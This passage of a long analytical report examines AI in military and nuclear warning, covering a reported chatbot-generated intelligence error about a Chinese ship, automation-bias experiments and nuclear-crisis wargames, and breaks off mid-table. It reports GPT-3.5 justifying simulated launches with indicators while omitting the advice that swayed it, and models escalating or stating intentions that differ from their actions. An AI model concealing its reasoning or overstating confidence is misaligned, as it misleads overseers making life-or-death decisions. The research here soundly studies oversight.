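| Late check | Officials examine the report more closely, find the error and stop the operation | What prompted them to look |

Retellings differ on the second step. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave the chatbot the mixture of public and secret data. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says the system combined open sources with material from government databases. If the system did this, the analyst might not have known what its answer was based on, whereas an analyst who had chosen the documents would at least have known which ones to reread.

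### How the guess came to look certain

A cargo list rarely proves that goods are meant for a weapons programme, because many industrial parts also have civilian uses, so the chatbot's conclusion was an inference. An analyst making such an inference would normally state a level of confidence and say which source supports which claim, so that readers can challenge the weakest part of the reasoning. A chatbot can express a weak inference as fluently as a strong one, and when it merges several sources, readers may be unable to tell which of them the conclusion depends on.

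The second use of AI then hid where the conclusion came from. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the report was formatted like any other, and Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* says military officials trust that format. Their trust was reasonable as long as the format usually meant an analyst had weighed the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that such reports have been right 90 per cent of the time and a chatbot's reading of a manifest is right 30 per cent of the time. A commander who doesn't know a chatbot was involved will put the chance of nuclear cargo at 90 per cent. The Gettysburg's crew had a similar problem because they didn't know about the IFF fault.

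People approved every step. The analyst approved the document for circulation, and commanders approved preparations assuming it was accurate. In the public accounts, nobody questioned the inference until the aircraft were in the air. Hindustan Times notes that the United States had vowed to keep nuclear weapons from Iran, so commanders may have been expecting a shipment of this kind and found the inference easier to believe.

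*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who studies crisis simulations at Stanford. She said bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on doubts about their data, but AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from. In 1993, long before chatbots, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran.

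Keating calls the 2026 case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The analyst did pass on a false answer, but it is unclear whether the analyst trusted the chatbot too much or had too little time to check. CNN's sources mentioned both problems. According to The Indian Express, some officials said AI had increased the pressure to produce and share reports quickly, and Știrile ProTV relays a concern that younger analysts are especially likely to trust the tools. Training might correct misplaced trust, but it would do little to help an analyst who has no time to reread the intelligence.

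### The evidence and the official response

Everything known about the operation comes from anonymous sources. According to Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, four sources told CNN about the planned interception, two about the boarding team and two about the aircraft. Other outlets mostly repeat CNN's account, so their reports add little confirmation.

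One source said that the report "almost started a war". War was possible, but only if the team had boarded the ship, China had responded with force, and the fighting had spread. Boarding would also have given the Americans a chance to discover that the cargo was harmless. The Maritime Executive expected a significant diplomatic incident, which seems more likely than war. The dispute over the *Yinhe* ended after an inspection that China had agreed to, but an armed boarding without consent would have been much more provocative.

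The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. It later neither confirmed nor denied the incident to The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*), saying that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning and that it is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, sent a letter asking for investigations by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they wanted the watchdogs to have unrestricted access and to look for other failures not yet public. They also wanted analytic standards that would keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence report that agencies circulate. Their letter relied on press reports, so it is not separate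 evidence that the incident happened. It is unclear whether an inquiry has begun or whether the military has adopted new rules for checking such reports. Keating reports that after a different case, the bombing of a school in the Iranian city of Minab, the contractor Palantir modified its Maven targeting system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

The military is using AI more widely. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million personnel access to it. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes agreements in May to install models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on classified networks, partly to "streamline data synthesis". TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used the department's GenAI.mil service,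 entering tens of millions of prompts within five months. Most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with military targets. But if even one in a million led to a false report that reached commanders, they would have received tens of such reports in that time.

### Errors of sensitivity and interpretation

The 2023 difficulty began when NORAD adjusted the sensitivity of its radars, which changed what they showed. Officials then had to decide what to do about objects they could not identify. The 2026 error came from interpreting information about the ship's cargo, not from detecting the ship, so adjusting a detection threshold would not have prevented it. More data might have helped an analyst who compared the sources, but it could also have given the chatbot more material for a plausible story.

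The first case also suggests that a warning label would not have been enough in the second. American leaders knew in 2023 that the objects were unidentified, and fired anyway. Commanders who knew that the claim about nuclear cargo was a chatbot's guess might still have prepared to board. However, the danger of a clash with China would have given them a much stronger reason to check first.

A rule requiring human approval before the use of force would not have stopped the shootdowns or, by itself, exposed the error about the ship. The late check succeeded partly because boarding a ship takes preparation and the aircraft could turn back. If the same false report had triggered an automated strike, officials would have had to find the error before the weapon fired.

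## Experiments on how people treat uncertain alerts and machine advice

Reducing false alarms makes a mistaken response less likely only if people do not become much readier to act on the remaining alerts. It is hard to learn how trust changes from accidents and close calls, because they differ from one another in many ways at once. Experimenters can vary one factor at a time, such as how often an alarm is wrong or whether advice comes from a person or a machine. But experiments are less realistic, because participants do not believe that missiles are on the way.

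### Why people stop responding to alarms

Psychologists distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on as normal while it is silent). False alarms mostly reduce compliance, while missed events mostly reduce reliance because people start checking for themselves.

Designers of safety alarms try to miss as few dangerous events as possible, so they usually set the detection threshold very low, and most alarms are false. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can lower operators' trust, so that they respond more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

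Studies of drivers give mixed results on how strong the effect is. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* describes two experiments with sound cues warning of road hazards. In the first, the system's only errors were missed hazards. The second added false alarms, and participants ignored the cues whether or not the system was fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies also found that false alarms reduced compliance, and one found slower responses to critical events. Others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one study false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed something.

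Ignoring an alarm can be sensible when almost all alarms are false. But an officer who has correctly dismissed alerts for years may dismiss them just as quickly in a crisis, when they are more likely to be real.

*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that an early alert leaves more time for the threat to disappear, which would make the alert a false alarm and could reduce compliance with the next one. Missile-warning staff also have to choose between warning sooner and being more certain.

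People also miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* compared three groups of 20 people. Those who were falsely told they were performing badly raised more false alarms than the control group, a large difference of 1.29 standard deviations. Their ability to tell whether a target was present did not measurably improve, so they had mainly become more willing to report one. Blaming a crew for a missed attack, such as the one on the Stark, could also lead it to raise more false alarms.

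### Alerts that state a likelihood

A yes-or-no alarm gives the same signal for strong and weak evidence. A graded alarm could help people decide which alerts to check first. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, of which 10 are real, and a crew has time to check 20. If all the alerts look alike, the crew will find two real ones on average. If the system marks 20 alerts as more likely to be real, and eight of them are, the crew will find eight by checking those 20.

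This works only if the grades are accurate and people respond differently to each grade. In *The message matters*, participants searched medical images for rare cancers with computer prompts that said either that a cancer was present or that one was likely. People raised more false alarms when a prompt pointed to a cancer, and the more cautious wording did not measurably change this. The wording did affect how well they detected cancers. The experiment is only a partial test of graded alerts, because each participant saw only one wording. A fuller test would give the same person several grades, each with a different chance of being right.

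Showing people more about the machine can also make their decisions worse. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* reports an experiment with about 600 people. A more transparent aid led to more false alarms when the aid was right 33 or 66 per cent of the time, with small to moderate effects of 0.32 and 0.45 standard deviations. At 83 per cent accuracy, transparency made no difference. The Pentagon wants its threat-synthesis software to show its reasoning and confidence scores. These features may help, but on this evidence they could also make a poor system more persuasive.

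Letting people request a machine's results seems safer than displaying them automatically. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, 19 participants raised far fewer false alarms with an interactive aid than with an automatic one, though wrong cues still increased false alarms with both. Staff at a warning centre could similarly record their own assessment of a doubtful track before seeing the software's, if they can spare the extra seconds.

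### Identifying aircraft with human or machine advice

The largest experiment in a military setting is reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants learned whether this adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and could then change their answer.

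Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, measured by their combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The estimate for people with the most background is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

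People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was a person or a machine. This description made more difference to people who already trusted AI.

Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because following correct advice is sensible. Even with no time limit, the average participant also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice that might be right. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about whose advice people accept than about whether they abandon sound judgements.

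### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

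| Response to AI advice, easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row includes trials in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The second comes from a regression on the 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusted for sex, age, practice accuracy, and background and trust in AI. About half the advice was wrong, so the second row is roughly double the first. The second row is the better measure of how often wrong advice misleads someone. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians. Neither row counts people who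 had already chosen the wrong answer before the machine gave the same answer.

Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. The figure is hard to interpret that way. If half the advice was correct, 44 per cent of all trials is almost nine in ten of the trials with correct advice, and people are unlikely to have rejected that much good advice. The count probably includes many people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot tell distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer with this measure.

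The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making may explain it. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians, but also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to think it more accurate than people. They were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The regression adjusts for this, and neither practice accuracy nor background in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Other possible explanations include motivation and the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became everyday tools. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Isolating the effect of training would require an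 experiment that trained some cadets and not others.

### Following a machine that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger over-trust. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

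When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. People still used some judgement, as they were more likely to switch when their first answer was wrong. If they had reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent. Those who switched had also been less confident in their first answer, at 49 on a scale of 100 compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

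The robot had a face, gestures and a varied way of speaking, which most military software lacks. A second experiment compared more and less humanlike virtual robots and found only modestly greater trust in the most humanlike one. People reversed most of the decisions the robot contested, whichever version they saw, so its humanlike features do not explain much of the result. A more important limit is that participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was useless.

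In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants tried to pick out a terrorist from a group. Without advice, nobody chose the person labelled C. When participants heard that an AI had picked C, 35 per cent chose C too, explaining that they trusted the AI. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that participants trusted the AI more than they would have trusted a confident colleague.

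### Officers who ignore or discount the machine

Other experiments with military participants have found little sign of over-trust. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each cadet watched 12 clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

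The cadets did need help. In one set of higher-resolution clips, the statistical model implies that they decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when it was a camera. Accurate labels could have prevented many mistaken shots, but did not measurably reduce them. The cadets knew in advance that labels could be wrong, and may have decided to ignore them all. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

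*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, examined a decision closer to real operations. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to an essay by Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers (Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference.

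The researchers found no automation bias and described the reluctance as algorithm aversion. It could also have been reasonable caution, because refusing a machine's recommendation is an error only if the machine is at least as reliable as the alternative. Explanations that close the gap by making people readier to approve strikes help only when the targets are correct, and otherwise do harm. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

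Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior people: officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. His method was a conjoint experiment, which shows people descriptions whose features vary at random and estimates how much each feature affects their answers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main effects were:

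| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From partial to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From the fewest to the most civilian deaths | −0.31 |

Whether allies or adversaries used the same technology made no clear difference. The officers were also fairly consistent, giving the same answer 87 per cent of the time when Lushenko repeated a description.

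The officers' stated trust in AI may still differ from how they would act. The survey had no right answers, so it cannot show whether anyone trusted AI too much or too little. It also specified how many civilians would die and how much the technology would contribute to the mission, neither of which an officer facing an alert would know. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

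### A simulated nuclear warning

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the experiment that most closely resembles responding to a nuclear warning. It put 113 people in a position similar to Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

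One group had no AI. The other two also saw risk assessments that Tao had written to suit the experiment but presented as the output of a language model trained on military data. The first four crises were training, after which participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI performed well in all four for one of the AI groups, but for the other it failed once, giving an unreasonably high warning in a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

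| Experience with the AI | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI reliable in training | 31.4% |
| AI failed once in training | 9.1% |

If a real system raised commanders' readiness to launch by this much, it would have to cut false alarms by at least 72 per cent to avoid increasing the number of mistaken launches. But the result is too uncertain to use as a forecast. The percentages are consistent with groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, which would mean that only 18 people launched. With those numbers, the gap between the first two groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

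Tao also lists several weaknesses. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. The experiment tested the effect in only one crisis, and no group received the same advice from a human expert, so people might have been equally willing to follow a credible person. Those who had seen the AI succeed four times also had some reason to follow its advice.

The effect of a single failure can be explained in two ways. Tao suggests that participants began to judge the AI's output more critically, but they may instead have begun to ignore it, as people do after a false alarm in the cry-wolf experiments. Distinguishing the two would require another crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators looked harmless. If people who had seen a failure also ignored that warning, the training would have replaced the mistake of trusting a false warning with that of ignoring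 a true one.

Tao gave the same task to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times under each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. After a record of reliable advice, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited only the indicators and not the advice that had apparently changed its decision. An officer who read that explanation would think the model had found independent evidence of an attack. Results from two long-superseded models and one set of instructions are weak evidence about current systems, but they are a reason not to count a second AI as independent if it has seen the first one's answer.

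### When people trust too much or too little

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the participants had very different evidence of their own. The Australian cadets could watch the stranger themselves and ignored the labels. The people in the drone simulation had only a fading memory of a symbol and mostly deferred to the robot. In the aircraft experiment, people who did better in practice usually switched less. People seem to rely on a machine when they cannot judge the evidence for themselves, though no single experiment has varied their ability to judge it across all the tasks.

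If so, over-trust is a greater danger for a president than for a duty officer. The president would hear a summary of satellite and radar data and have almost no means of checking it. During the false alarm of November 1979, duty officers could check the warning against direct sensor data. If software merged those feeds into one assessment, duty officers would have much the same difficulty checking it as the president.

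Trusting the machine too little can also be dangerous, and it does not always make people more cautious. People who distrust it may dismiss a correct warning and miss a real attack, or dismiss a correct all-clear and respond to a false alarm. Trust therefore makes escalation more or less likely depending on what the machine reports. Most of these experiments concern advice about a threat already on the screen, so they provide much less evidence about whether officers would believe software that advised standing down.

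In peacetime, trusting a nuclear warning alarm too much is probably a more urgent problem than trusting it too little, because nearly every alarm is false. Trusting too little matters more for a crew under frequent missile attack, where many alarms are real and rejecting a real one can be fatal.

### Which training and displays changed behaviour

The strongest evidence for a training method is Tao's result, in which one experience of failure cut launches from 31.4 to 9.1 per cent. This is consistent with John Hawley's advice that Patriot crews should learn from experience where their software goes wrong. Only telling people that the machine can make mistakes is less reliable. The robot in the drone simulation gave such a warning, and people still followed its advice. The Australian cadets also received one and may have ignored good labels as a result.

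The evidence for general education about AI is weaker. In the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than those with almost none, so a short introductory course could conceivably increase overreliance. However, the survey compared people who already differed in many ways and did not test the effect of teaching them about AI.

Explanations made military personnel in Israel as willing to act on AI information as on human intelligence, while in the medical-image experiment a transparent but inaccurate aid led to more false alarms. In both cases people were more willing to accept the machine's output, which is an improvement only if that output is accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to check the machine's output independently. The interactive aid for finding cancers does this, although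 that experiment had only 19 participants.

A good test of any such measure would count both how often people follow wrong alerts and how often they reject correct ones. Many studies report only one of these errors clearly, so a measure that halved the first could look successful even if it doubled the second.

### What no experiment has tested

Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the rarity of a nuclear attack. If one alert in 2,000 were real, a participant who handled one every minute would wait about 33 hours for a real alert. Experimenters therefore use a few trials in which people expect to meet an enemy within minutes. Tao's participants saw four results from the AI before the final crisis, whereas a warning officer might see a system perform well for years. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found more automation bias when automation was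 consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Long experience with a good system could therefore produce more over-trust than any of these experiments measured.

When the stakes are real, fear of a terrible mistake might make people check more carefully, but stress and lack of time might make them depend more on the machine. Tao gives reasons for both effects and does not claim to know which is stronger.

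Almost 700 emergency and security professionals took part in a simulation by Christopher Whyte, and Lushenko's respondents were senior officers. But nobody has published a test of how the commanders who would assess a missile attack respond to wrong AI advice. The closest behavioural evidence comes from cadets, Israeli personnel making targeting decisions, and members of the public.

Nearly all the participants also decided alone. In a group, one person's doubts may correct an error, as in the nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980. But people may also fail to challenge a mistake, as in the Gettysburg's carrier group. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams. These could also test what happens when people are under standing orders to trust the software.

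Kahn and colleagues also could not measure how often people fail to act because no alert has appeared, since participants in the aircraft experiments always gave their own answer before receiving the machine's. In a warning centre, failing to act for this reason would mean missing an attack.

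## Simulated nuclear crises with human players and with language models

Participants in most of these experiments made short, separate choices about a picture, a label or a page of indicators. A crisis simulation gives players a role and a story, and sometimes a team to argue with. Researchers have less control in a simulation, because players may be reacting to any part of the story.

### Fifteen minutes as president

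*The Nuclear Biscuit* is a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays an American president during a nuclear alert. It is named after the card that carries the president's identification codes. Its designers are Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH). According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they ran it as a study in late 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington.

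The VR simulation begins with an alarm and a voice telling the president to follow a military officer (D'Agostino 2022, *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*). Early-warning systems have reported missiles heading for the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the player has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. When the time runs out, the attack will destroy the American land-based missiles. Riles's introduction to an interview with Weiner, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, gives the player only seven or eight minutes, close to the seven in Blair's timetable. This shorter figure may leave out the evacuation and briefing.

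Most participants launched, but reports differ on how many. Press accounts say 90 per cent of 79 participants did, while Riles gives two-thirds. Kütt said in The Guardian's *'15 minutes to save the world'* that most people chose an option that escalated the conflict and very few did not respond at all, which fits the higher figure better. The two figures may refer to different groups, since Weiner and Kütt also showed the simulation to officials and congressional staff. Weiner and Kütt (2025) archived transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, with release set for December 2025, but no published paper appears to confirm either figure.

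Even the lower figure, two-thirds, is higher than the one in two chance, on average, that Barrett and colleagues assumed leaders would have of launching on a false alarm in a crisis. Using two-thirds instead would raise the crisis part of their risk estimate by a third, and using 90 per cent would raise it by four-fifths.

A participant who launches may have overlooked the possibility of a false alarm, or may have considered it and judged the attack probably real, so the launch rate does not measure how often people made mistakes. The Guardian reports Weiner's observation that people felt they were deciding under uncertainty, and Riles writes that they launched even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Measuring how much the doubt affected their decisions would require launch rates at several levels of confidence, which public accounts do not give. If as many people launched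 on a 50 per cent warning as on a 99 per cent warning, they were ignoring the doubt. An abstract from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes one experiment and two controlled observations, and concludes more broadly that the results call into question how rationally a president would decide.

In Riles's summary, Weiner's explanation is that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect military assets before human lives. The simulation encourages this by telling players when they will lose their missiles. Real officers might well tell a president the same thing, so the pressure may be realistic, but the result applies to a president who hears the decision described that way.

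Global Zero, which campaigns to end launch on warning, helped to design and fund the project. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, Weiner described both raising awareness and doing research as aims. This link to advocacy is a further reason to wait for the full data before relying on a percentage, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

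### How the list of options affects the choice

The launch rate may also depend on which options the player is shown. Weiner tested this in a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025). Some people chose only among strikes with different death tolls, while others also had an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concluded that these people had wanted to avoid launching but had not thought of rejecting the whole list.

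*Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, describes the same pattern and lists the study behind it as a manuscript. IFSH describes the choices in The Nuclear Biscuit as strikes of different sizes, so the list of choices may have raised the launch rate there too.

Paul Slovic and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, found a related effect in a survey about a war with Iran. People were more likely to choose a strike killing 100,000 civilians over no strike when the options also included a strike killing two million. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, in which a much worse alternative makes a bad one look moderate. The survey didn't include a missile warning, so it didn't test how people judge doubtful evidence. But it does show that a decision-support system could push a president towards launching by the way it lists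 the options, even if its assessment of the attack were accurate.

### Teams that feared for their own command system

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams at universities, military colleges, a nuclear weapons laboratory and other places. More than half of the players had at least 15 years' professional experience, and 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region.

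In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in the region and moves its forces. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from a list of 16 actions. The two scenarios together took about three hours. There was no opposing team, so players never saw the consequences of their plans. Eighteen teams played only the first scenario.

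The researchers randomly varied two pieces of intelligence. An "exploit" was a cyber weapon that would probably prevent the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. A "vulnerability" meant that the neighbour had such a weapon against the team's nuclear command system. The two briefings used almost the same wording, including the warning that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
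|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work if they tried to use them. The wargame therefore did not support the prediction of many strategists, who had expected the vulnerability to be the more dangerous of the two because a government that fears losing control of its weapons might use them while it can.

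The exploit had the opposite effect. Nine of the 97 teams in the second scenario used nuclear weapons, and all nine had the exploit. About half of all teams had it, so the chance of that result would have been roughly one in 500 if the exploit had made no difference. This is fairly strong evidence that the exploit mattered, although nine teams are too few to say by how much. Schneider and colleagues attribute the effect to overconfidence. Players tended to trust their own cyber weapon and play down the neighbour's, even though the descriptions of the two matched. In the second scenario, about 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

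Leaders who would show restraint after learning of a cyber vulnerability may not do so after a missile alert. A cyber vulnerability gives them reason to think that an order to fire might fail, whereas incoming missiles give them a deadline to use working weapons before losing them. Players of The Nuclear Biscuit faced that deadline, and most launched. The two results are compatible because fear for one's weapons can encourage caution or haste, depending on the threat.

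### Delegation, automation and nuclear alert

Some teams protected themselves against the vulnerability by giving up control. One wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders", meaning orders to retaliate even if leaders could not give a command. Another planned to move its command system to "an autonomous level". A third authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this policy. Schneider and colleagues consider this the vulnerability's more insidious danger. They say that many teams delegated or automated control, but they give no count, so readers cannot tell how much more common this was than among teams with no vulnerability.

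The third team's order is the part of the wargame most relevant to false alarms. A commander may lose contact with headquarters because of a cyberattack, a broken cable or a faulty computer. Under that order, mistaking either fault for sabotage could lead to a nuclear launch without any missile warning. According to Blair, NORAD's crisis rule on lost sensors carried a similar risk.

Such losses might be common in a crisis if governments behaved as the teams did. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability. Many thought a covert cyberattack was less likely to escalate the conflict than an air strike. The wargame had no opposing team, so it could not test whether the victim would see it that way.

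More teams also raised their nuclear readiness as the crisis grew worse. In the first scenario, 38 of 115 teams (33 per cent) put nuclear forces on alert, compared with 79 of 97 (81 per cent) in the second. In the earlier model of North and South, restraint on either side was enough to stop the exchange of alerts. Judging by the second scenario, such restraint may be rare once a rival has mobilised its nuclear forces. However, the neighbour had also invaded, so many teams might have raised their readiness even without the mobilisation. The wargame also did not measure whether the other side would detect an alert and mistake it for preparation to attack, both of which are necessary for the exchange to continue.

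Playing in teams may have prevented some nuclear launches. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. This may partly explain why so few teams used nuclear weapons while most players of The Nuclear Biscuit did, although the absence of any incoming attack in the teams' game is probably more important. An American president can hear objections from advisers but does not need their consent.

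A smaller exercise involved AI more directly but provides weaker evidence. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces with autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game illustrates how this could happen, but it simulated fighting between military forces, not the assessment of a nuclear warning.

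For the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), more than 60 officials, technical experts and others met in Washington that April to discuss four imagined futures. The futures differed in how far governments had put AI into nuclear command and how closely people supervised it. Strategic warning was one of three topics. The published exercise reports no results, so it offers no evidence about how people would act.

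### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also given the leader's role to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies, from 2024, which raised the concern that such models might recommend aggression. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario and barely reflected differences in the characters involved.

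Kenneth Payne, a strategy professor at King's College London, thought these designs left too little room for reputation and learning. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 longer games. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. One power had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a risk-taking leader.

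Each turn, the model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public statement of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score but showed the models only descriptions in words. Tactical nuclear use started at 450, a threat of strategic nuclear attack scored 850, and all-out war scored 1,000.

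Counting both sides of the game against itself, each model played 14 times:

| Model | Reached 450 (tactical use) | Reached 850 (strategic threat) | Reached 1,000 (all-out war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
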